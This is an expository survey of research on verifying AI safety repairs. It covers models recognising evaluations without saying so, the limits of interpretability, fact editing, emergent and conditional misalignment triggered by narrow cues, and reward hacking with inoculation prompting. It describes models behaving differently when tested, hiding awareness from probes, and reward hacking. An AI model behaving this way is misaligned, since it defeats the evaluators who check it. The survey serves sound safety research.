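Better tests could make models less likely to notice that they are being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that this awareness depends on whether the task is plausible, not on how realistic the scenario is. If that holds generally, testers should spend less effort on making fake emails convincing and more on choosing tasks that someone would really ask for. But they may not find a simple rule for which tasks to avoid. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compared how often models mentioned testing across different research activities and motives, and found no clear pattern.

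Developers can also study real conversations, where there is no test for the model to recognise. This works for common, mild failures, and it is how OpenAI found the goblin problem in its models. It works badly for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Testers have to invent situations to check for those, and a model may recognise that a situation is invented.

For such failures, a developer would need to know whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test. One way to check is to suppress the recognition inside the model and see whether its behaviour gets worse, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the blackmail test. But a developer needs some knowledge of the mechanism to trust this method. When Zhuang and Aranguri added a direction intended to reduce awareness of testing, some kinds of awareness fell more than others. Among the answers that still mentioned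 a test, the share that mentioned only abilities fell from 28.9% to 18.7%, while the share that mentioned only safety fell from 43.9% to 37.7%. A developer who reported only the overall drop in awareness could miss that awareness of safety testing, the kind most closely linked to refusals, had largely survived.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether current methods can detect a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that print the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Then they trained it to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The symbol gave each answer a label showing whether the model had recognised a test, which earlier studies had lacked. It appeared in nearly all answers to one set of multiple-choice exam questions but in only 5% of answers to one set of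 harmful requests, so the model mainly recognised tests that looked like exams.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal values before it appeared. They used ten simple classifiers, 22 measures based on the words associated with those values, and a second model trained to answer questions about such values. None was reliable, although the researchers consider this easier than detecting awareness in a model that hides it completely. So when a patched model behaves well on a test, its developer can't yet rely on these methods to tell whether the model recognised the test, let alone whether it would have behaved differently if it hadn't.

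## Can interpretability supply the missing explanation?

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Developers might hope to use it to learn what caused a failure, what a patch changed and when the change will hold. In this field, Lee and colleagues traced some of GPT-2's toxic output to particular stored vectors, but Donnelly and colleagues couldn't reliably tell from a model's internal values whether it had recognised a test. How much developers can rely on an explanation of this kind depends on how researchers have tested it and how much of the model it leaves out.

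### Testing a claim about a mechanism

Each neuron in a network computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that stand for something describable, such as French text or an angry tone. They also look for circuits, which are connected parts that together carry out a step of the model's work. The first finding is usually a correlation, such as a neuron being active whenever the text is French. To test whether the model uses that neuron to handle French, researchers predict what changing its activation will do, then make the change and check the prediction. They should also change other neurons by a similar amount for comparison, because almost any damage to a network alters its output.

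*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely after two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. If the neuron's function is to add "John", switching it off should make that answer less likely after both prompts and leave most other answers alone. Shone and Dunlap test hypotheses by switching neurons off, or by moving their outputs to other layers to see whether the outputs keep the same meaning there.

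Researchers can also test a written description of what a neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then gave the descriptions to a judge model. The judge told passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced its activations with ones the judge had guessed from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage the researchers thought a substitute could repair.

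Passing these tests is real evidence for the descriptions, because they could have failed. But 95% accuracy can still mean many false alarms if a neuron is rarely strongly active. Suppose a neuron responds to one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. The judge will then raise more than 50 false alarms for every passage it correctly identifies. Such a description could tell a developer roughly what the neuron does, but would be a poor basis for an alarm.

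### Faithfulness and completeness

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the model actually uses. It is complete if it includes everything in the model that contributes to the behaviour. A faithful explanation can be incomplete, which is a particular danger when trying to remove a behaviour.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever either of two internal parts, A or B, is active, and both are active on all 100 test prompts. Researchers switch off everything involved in the behaviour except A. The model still gives 100 harmful answers, so they conclude that A causes them. Their explanation is faithful, since the model does use A and A is enough to produce the answers. But if the developer patches the model by deleting A, B will still produce all 100 answers.

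We can state both requirements more exactly. Let M be the whole model, C the set of parts named in the explanation, and F(X) the behaviour when only the parts in X are working. A common test of faithfulness is whether

F(C) ≈ F(M)

Completeness requires more. For every group of parts K that belongs to C,

F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K)

In the example, C contains only A. Removing A from C leaves nothing, so the explanation predicts no harmful answers. Removing A from M leaves B, and 100 harmful answers remain.

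In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used a test of this kind on GPT-2 small, which can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found components called attention heads that copy the right name into the answer. When they disabled these heads, others that had contributed little before took over much of the copying. The researchers added these backup heads to their circuit, bringing it to 26 heads. These can form about 67 million possible groups K, too many to check one by one, but a deliberate search still found groups for which the circuit and the model behaved differently.

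Passing this test for every group would show only that the explanation is complete for the prompts the researchers used. The comparison can't reveal a third mechanism that is inactive on all of those prompts, because removing it changes nothing. Most interpretability experiments also begin with a set of prompts, so a developer can't solve the problem of untested conditions just by looking inside the model.

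Completeness also makes an explanation harder to understand. Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that the most faithful explanation of a network would be a full description of it, which is too complex for anyone to follow. An explanation people can understand has to leave something out, so researchers have to show that the omissions don't matter for their purpose.

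Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, identify a different limit, which arises when scientists explain an accurate model in order to learn about the world, for instance about the causes of a disease. Even a perfectly faithful explanation only describes how the model makes its predictions, and the disease may work in some other way. This is less of a problem for safety patches, because developers want to know about the model itself, but it matters when they name a feature. Calling an internal direction "harmfulness" implies that it tracks real harm, when it may track only the wording of typical harmful requests. Developers need evidence about the requests to check the name, because intervening on the direction can show only that the model uses it.

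### Explanations that mislead

Attribution maps, also called saliency maps, have been some of the most popular explanations for image models. They highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to the model's answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods of making them. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so a map that explained the learned behaviour should have changed completely. Some methods passed, but the maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the researchers randomised the higher layers. These maps still outlined the objects in the picture, much as a simple edge detector would, and people had found them convincing because of those outlines.

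Schuster and Boge still see reason for pessimism about such methods, because many of them approximate a model's behaviour from outside instead of describing its computations. They propose two checks. First, a single method should give consistent explanations in related cases. Second, different methods should agree. Consistency comes first because the methods may all agree and still be wrong. For example, two methods that both highlight edges will agree about almost any picture.

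A more basic difficulty is that researchers usually have no independent record of what a network computes, so they can't compare an explanation with the truth. They can avoid this problem by building a model whose mechanism they know, as Jain and colleagues did with letter counting and Donnelly and colleagues did with the § symbol. This tests whether a method can find a planted mechanism, which may be easier than finding one that ordinary training produced.

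Interventions are stronger evidence than maps, but they can also mislead. Suppose a network holds two numbers, d and m, while it processes a picture. The number d is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but no later part of the network uses it. The output depends on m, but m is 0 for every ordinary picture, so the network must tell cats from dogs some other way. A researcher who doesn't know this studies the sum d + m, which equals d for ordinary pictures and so looks like a cat detector. The researcher runs the network on a dog and raises the sum from −1 to +1 by adding 1 to each number, which gives d = 0 and m = 1. The change in m makes the network answer "cat", so the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network normally uses the sum to recognize cats.

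The researcher predicted this result and got it, but the change worked through a route that the network never uses on ordinary pictures. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that the same illusion occurs in language models. If a developer makes this mistake with a patch, the patch may work even though its explanation is false and the original cause of the failure remains. To guard against this, researchers can check whether the value they changed also varies in ordinary use, and whether the network needs that variation to produce its usual results.

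Sparse autoencoders can mislead in another way. Researchers train these second networks to re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a very long list, then study the features instead of the original neurons. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when a model has to run on the autoencoder's version of its activations at one layer, its predictions usually become as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. So the features, however easy to read, left out much of what the model was using. *Methodological disaster zone* cites a later result that these autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for detecting and controlling concepts inside models.

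*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms. The known problems it lists with autoencoders include features that change when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. It also proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms and cites recent calls for those claims to be reproducible and falsifiable. Eight years after Adebayo and colleagues' test, the field still has no agreed standard for when an explanation is good enough.

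### Proof as a test of understanding

The strictest standard so far comes from software verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program does what it should. Jason Gross, who proposed it with his colleagues, had worked on verifying the encryption code that protects web traffic, according to AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025). Under this standard, someone who understands how a network works should be able to give a shorter proof of how well it performs than someone who doesn't.

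In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each network received a list of K numbers and had to output the largest. One can prove a network's accuracy without understanding it by running it on every possible list. For lists of four numbers, each from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, or nearly 17 million.

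Understanding the network makes a shorter proof possible. These networks work roughly by giving the most attention to the largest number in the list and copying it to the output. A prover who knows this can go through the ordered pairs of numbers, of which there are only 64², or 4,096, and check that the larger number gets more attention. The prover must also check that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly and show that whatever the explanation ignores is too small to change the answer.

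Leaving things out of an explanation weakens the guarantee. As ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains, a proof that checks every input gives the best possible bound on accuracy but is very long. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies between these two extremes and applied them to networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and among the explanations they compared, the more faithful ones gave tighter bounds. A compact proof therefore tests an explanation for both errors and important omissions, since either would result in a poor bound or a longer proof.

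The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never matches a network's weights exactly, and the small differences have no pattern that a prover can summarise. A proof therefore has to allow for the worst case, in which all of them shift the output in the same direction. If 100 parts of a network each differ from the explanation by up to 0.01, the total could reach 1, whereas independent random differences would typically add up to about 0.1. Even if the network works well, the prover can't assume that the differences will cancel out.

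Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross later extended the method to other small networks, which had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine. Their proofs ran about three times as fast as checking every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, which suggests that those explanations had missed something. But the speedup was modest, and the proofs did not guarantee 95% accuracy for more than half the networks, even though a computer can check every pair in moments. A language model has far more possible inputs, and "acceptably safe" has no exact definition to put into a proof.

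The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, suggests using "heuristic explanations" instead of proofs. These treat the leftover differences as unrelated noise unless someone finds a pattern in them. To compare explanations, ARC adds up the information needed to state each one and to describe whatever it fails to predict, and a lower total is better. In an invented example, a network answers 1,000 yes–no questions correctly. Treating each right answer as a lucky guess leaves 1,000 bits unexplained. An explanation that takes 200 bits to state and gives each right answer a probability of 99.9% leaves only about 1.4 bits unexplained, for a much lower total of about 201 bits.

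This makes the problem more tractable but weakens the guarantee in cases that matter for safety. The assumption that the unexplained part of a model is unrelated noise fails if that part contains a harmful mechanism. Even an actual proof may not help, because most of these proofs concern average accuracy. A network that is right on 99.9% of 17 million lists is wrong on about 17,000 of them. The proof doesn't limit what those errors have in common, and an attacker could look for them.

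### How readable are networks?

In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track but warned that AI was advancing faster than interpretability. He wanted the method to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That would be very useful, but it would not show that a model has no remaining problems.

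Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was less hopeful when he spoke to 80,000 Hours the same year. He had once hoped that researchers might fully reverse-engineer models, but no longer saw a realistic way to understand enough of their messy internals to give robust guarantees. He still thought the field worthwhile alongside other safety methods, and had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers that can be useful without a full account of the model.

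Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a stronger criticism in 2025, arguing that years of work on mechanistic interpretability had produced few practical results and that large networks, like weather systems or brains, may be too complex to explain part by part. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out almost everything in a terabyte-sized model. They recommended studying the broad patterns that many neurons form together. Their argument is a strong objection to compressing a whole model into something one person can hold in mind, but a weaker one to explaining a single behaviour or building a large reference work that people and AI systems consult as needed.

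On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, claimed that such a reference work may be within reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that many researchers misread the evidence, some of which he helped produce, when they concluded that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron has several unrelated jobs. They had explained this by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

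His best-known example is a neuron in an old image model, InceptionV1, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames, while round shapes have the opposite effect. He noticed the V only after seeing pictures that activate the neuron, so he fitted the explanation to the original cats and cars rather than predicting them. The flames are better evidence if he expected them before checking. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

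Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In 2023, his own project at OpenAI had judged only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model. Chance alone could shift a figure from a sample that size by about four percentage points. The change in tools and criteria probably matters much more, and thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

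IBTimes UK reports that Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that understanding neurons one by one can guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects, which might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Other critics were harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

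Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, since they measure different things. A model's behaviour depends on how thousands of neurons act together, so someone can label individual neurons without understanding the behaviour, just as someone can know what nearly every word in a legal contract means without knowing what the contract allows.

The technical paper that followed in November supports a more careful version of Cammarata's claim. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons and also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the main groups of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This raised the model's loss, or average prediction error, by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest, but some are genuinely polysemantic. Their descriptions also work best where a neuron is most active.

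inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an informal post, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. In all four families of ordinary models, without separate groups of specialised neurons, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If this trend continues, each neuron may be readable, but anyone who wants to explain a single word of a large model's output will have more of them to read.

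The same post includes a check similar to Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. Neurons in such models can look very selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two other such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with a standard method of grouping similar tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective. So in those models, much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens rather than from the neurons themselves. Nobody has yet run this check on the model from the November paper, where routing depends less on the token.

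Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, give the optimists some independent support. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's output at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. To make a model recall a fact incorrectly, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. A developer who wants to delete dangerous knowledge could therefore understand the neurons involved, but would have to find many of them.

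### Showing that a mechanism is gone

Suppose a developer patches a model that sometimes deceives its users and then claims that no mechanism for deception remains. The developer can use interventions to test whether the mechanism they found still works. But the claim also requires that nothing else in the model causes deception, and establishing that takes a complete explanation of the model, since any part that nobody understands could contain another such mechanism.

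By this standard, even Cammarata's figures leave a great deal unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so the 2–4% of poles that he and his colleagues don't yet understand would number about 65,000 to 130,000. The combinations that Nanda worries about make the task larger still, because 1.6 million neurons form more than a trillion pairs.

Average loss is also too coarse a measure to rule out a rare mechanism. Suppose a model's average loss is 2 units per token, so that a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. Suppose also that a harmful behaviour involves one token in 100,000, and that switching off weak activations cuts the probability of that token from nearly 1 to one in a million. This almost entirely removes the behaviour but adds only about 0.00014 to the average loss. More than 400 such behaviours could disappear without raising the loss by more than 2.9%, and researchers who studied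 only the remaining activations would never see them.

Barez and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the critical failures that other safety methods handle badly. They list incompleteness and scale among the open problems, and false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of the field's founders, has said that a large part of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If he is right, better tools will not be enough to supply the missing explanation.

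No published method can show that a working language model contains no harmful mechanism of a given kind. Researchers can come close only for tiny networks with a limited set of inputs, where they can check every case or prove a bound that covers them all. For larger models, a developer can defend the narrower claim that a particular circuit no longer affects the patched model's answers to certain kinds of request, and that a search for substitutes found none.

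The value of that search depends on how often it would find a substitute when one exists. A developer can measure this by planting known mechanisms in copies of the model and asking researchers to find them without being told where they are. If the researchers find all 30 planted mechanisms in a test, the rule from reliability testing gives a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the rate at which they miss mechanisms of that kind. The bound wouldn't apply to mechanisms that training has spread so thinly through the model that no one knows how to imitate them.

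## Does knowing the cause lead to better repairs?

An explanation that can't prove a model safe could still help developers choose a better repair, just as a mechanic who knows which part of an engine has failed can avoid replacing the others. Researchers have tested this idea on learned systems, with mixed results.

### Editing a fact where the model stores it

Language models learn some facts in pretraining that are wrong or go out of date. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that rewrites a single fact by changing the weights of one layer. They used causal tracing, a technique for locating information inside a model, to choose the layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a fact.

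In one example of causal tracing, a model reads a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in, and gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Researchers then add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.1%. Finally, they run the noisy version again but put back the original values at a few neighbouring layers. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those values carried information about the fact. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

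tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

To measure an edit, Hase and colleagues gave the model a false answer to learn, for instance that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They then calculated how much of the possible increase in that answer's probability the edit had achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" compared edit success with the results of causal tracing, a method for locating where a model stores a fact. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew, and edited each fact at nine layers. If it helps to edit a fact where the model stores it, edits should work best at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for the editing method ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other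 layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

This surprised people because tracing had guided the design of ROME, which works. Many other researchers had also confirmed their claims about where a model stores something by changing that place and watching the behaviour change. Hase and colleagues point out that this check doesn't show whether a change somewhere else would have worked just as well. For many of the 652 facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and its successor normally edit, but edits within that range still succeeded.

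Part of the result may come from how well ROME works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But the finding also held for other editing methods and other tasks, where layer choice explained much less. One task was erasing a fact, the closest of them to what a safety patch might do. Across all these methods and tasks, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what layer choice explained.

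Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, the best layer for changing the model's answer need not be the one that holds the fact. Averaged over many facts, tracing still pointed to the early and middle layers, which are good places to edit, but it did not show which layer was best for a particular fact.

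All of these scores measure the edited model's outputs, so they don't show whether further training would restore the old fact, as it restored the suppressed abilities in Jain and colleagues' small models. A developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of a weapon needs more than a different answer, and location might still matter for that purpose. The experiments also used short factual prompts and fairly small models, so they don't settle whether location matters for broader behaviour, such as deception.

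### The persona behind the misconduct

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear in their tests when they trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. So the code itself didn't seem to be the cause. They suggested that the difference lay in whether the assistant's behaviour implied bad intentions.

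*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, looked for the internal mechanism. The researchers first showed that fine-tuning a model on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as fine-tuning it on insecure code. They then used a sparse autoencoder to express GPT-4o's activations in terms of 2.1 million features. They gave the model 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and picked out the 1,000 features whose average activation rose the most.

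To find out which of these features affect behaviour, Wang and colleagues added each one to the original GPT-4o's activations and checked whether the model began to misbehave. They kept the ten with the strongest effect. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models' activations reduced the misbehaviour. The strongest feature, which they named the "toxic persona", is usually active on text that quotes morally dubious characters, and also on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the others relate to sarcasm.

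One hypothesis is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including unpleasant ones. An unpleasant character is more likely to write insecure code, so fine-tuning on such code strengthens that character, and the model starts to show the character's other behaviour too. This would explain how narrow training data can produce broad misconduct.

The researchers chose the ten features because they could cause misconduct in the original model, so the fact that they do is only weak evidence for the explanation. Subtracting the same features also helped in models trained on different kinds of bad data, which is stronger evidence. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misconduct tests. Misconduct appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, so a developer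 monitoring the feature would have had an early warning. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to reward hack, although that model also scored zero on the main misconduct test.

The explanation is still incomplete. Adding any single feature to the original model produced a pattern of misconduct that matched none of the fine-tuned models, and Wang and colleagues say their understanding of how the features relate to behaviour is limited. Their case was also easy, because they already knew what the misconduct was, could provoke it with a few questions, and were comparing two versions of a model separated only by a short period of fine-tuning.

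### A repair that didn't need the explanation

The misconduct was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each. This cut the misconduct score to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, cutting the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

Neither repair used the persona features. A developer who had never heard of the toxic persona could have run the same training, and many would have tried it first. The persona account helps explain why training on good health advice repairs the damage from training on bad code, since both might act on the same persona. But the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The researchers suggest that training on a different subject mainly stops the misconduct from spreading and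 does less to undo what the model first learned.

Subtracting the toxic persona feature every time the model runs would be a repair based on the mechanism. Wang and colleagues showed that this suppresses misconduct, but when choosing how strongly to subtract it, they allowed up to 10% of answers to become incoherent, a rate few customers would accept.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested the more conventional repairs further with questions that resembled the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired model almost never misbehaved on the standard questions. But when a system prompt told it to write its answer inside Python code, 0.41% of its answers (about ten of 2,400) were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The repair had removed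 nearly all of the problem, but the standard questions did not detect what was left.

Mixing good examples in with the bad ones hid the problem much more effectively than adding them afterwards. GPT-4o's misconduct rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. But with the Python instruction, a model trained on only 20% insecure code had a rate of 22.3%. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

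A tester who didn't know about the recipes would be unlikely to include fishing trips in a safety test. Dubiński and colleagues could find these failures because they knew what the models had been trained on, and they didn't need to know which internal features produced the behaviour. Knowing how a failure began can therefore improve the test of a repair even if it doesn't suggest a new repair. This is harder for a company that has trained a model on data from thousands of sources, because it may not know which of them contain bad examples.

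### Giving a model permission to cheat

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in training similar to what it uses for its products. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the models' misconduct spread beyond the tasks on which they had learned to cheat. After further safety training based on human feedback, a model still misbehaved in some contexts but not others. The misconduct fell substantially when the researchers instead used inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions given during training to present the cheating as acceptable.

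This remedy comes from a hypothesis about the cause. A model rewarded for forbidden cheating may learn to be the kind of assistant that breaks rules, but if the instructions allow the cheating, it can learn to cheat without learning anything bad about its own character. Betley and colleagues had used the same reasoning to explain why training on insecure code seemed harmless when the code was written for a class.

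Later results make the class example less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues retested it by adding a sentence to each question saying that the user was preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, while models trained on secure code gave almost none. For GPT-4o models trained on insecure code for teaching, the rate was only 0.3%.

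Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting on an earlier experiment. Researchers had trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer, along with 3,000 harmless examples. When a question used the same unusual answer format as the 90, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, seven of the ten models they trained this way gave their name as Hitler in at most 1% of answers.

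When the researchers put the training prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100%, far above the rate without inoculation. Some of the models also called themselves Hitler when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between models. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and with it the behaviour returned only when the system prompt was very close to the one used in training.

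These experiments fine-tuned models on examples, usually written by another model, whereas Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. To get closer to Anthropic's setting, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write obviously false answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers along with the instruction that had produced them. When they tested the model with the exact training instruction, about 12% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with about 22% for a version trained on another model's false answers. Similar instructions, and ones with the opposite meaning, no longer caused any misaligned answers. A comparable change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

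The hypothesis therefore made a correct prediction, since inoculation greatly reduced misconduct under ordinary conditions. But an instruction with the opposite meaning brought the misconduct back, which should not have happened if permission had fully explained the cheating away. The models seem to have linked the misconduct to the form of the prompt as well as to its meaning. Zhao and colleagues found something similar with goblins, which appeared mostly under the training prompt when that prompt described a distinctive character. Part of the benefit of inoculation may therefore come from the prompt being distinctive, whatever it says. Researchers could test this by comparing an inoculation prompt with an equally distinctive one unrelated to cheating.

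Jose and Stastny's experiment also counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, since documents describing reward hacking as acceptable didn't stop the misconduct from spreading.

Choosing a good instruction also involves trial and error. In a separate study, described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers found that inoculation prompts tended to work better if they more strongly produced the bad behaviour before training, as one might expect if such prompts leave the model with less to learn. But they called the relationship noisy, which makes it hard to pick a prompt in advance. They also found that inoculation sometimes became less effective when they repeated the training data more times. The hypothesis has led to a useful repair, but developers can't yet use it to determine which instruction to use or how long its effect will last.

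### The car and the traffic cone

A developer has to know what is wrong before looking for its cause, and people's first guesses are often mistaken. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested whether an internal explanation could correct such guesses. Its system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), modifies the neural network that plans a car's route through traffic.

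The original planner scores 146 possible paths by how closely each resembles human driving and takes the one with the highest score. Kenny and colleagues replaced the last layer, which calculates the scores, with two new parts. One estimates how well the situation fits concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The other scores the paths using only those estimates. They trained the new parts to make the same choices as the original planner and left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulations, the modified planner drove about as well as the original, with differences of less than 1%.

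On a private test track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with much the same reading. The planner had apparently misclassified the scene as one with a stopped vehicle ahead.

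Removing the cone would have refuted the driver's guess, and anyone could have done that without looking inside the planner. Looking inside provided a better guess. That could save a lot of effort, because a team that blamed the cone might have trained the planner on more scenes with cones, and the car would probably have kept stopping. Motional, which developed the car, says the explanation helped researchers "ultimately resolve" the problem. That is a company's claim about its own technology, and the experiments in the *Nature* paper measured how well people understood the car, not whether repairs worked.

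The explanations improved people's understanding of the car's behaviour. Kenny and colleagues showed recordings of the track tests to nine Motional employees and 30 members of the public, first without the explanations and then with them. Eight of the employees and 27 of the others came closer to the real reason for the car's behaviour, or became more confident in it. The researchers then showed 100 people recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. Half of the situations were surprising, such as an unnecessary stop. In those, people who saw the explanations did better than people who saw only information about the car's motion, by about one standard deviation at saying why the car had acted as it did and about 0.6 of a standard deviation at predicting what it would do under different conditions.

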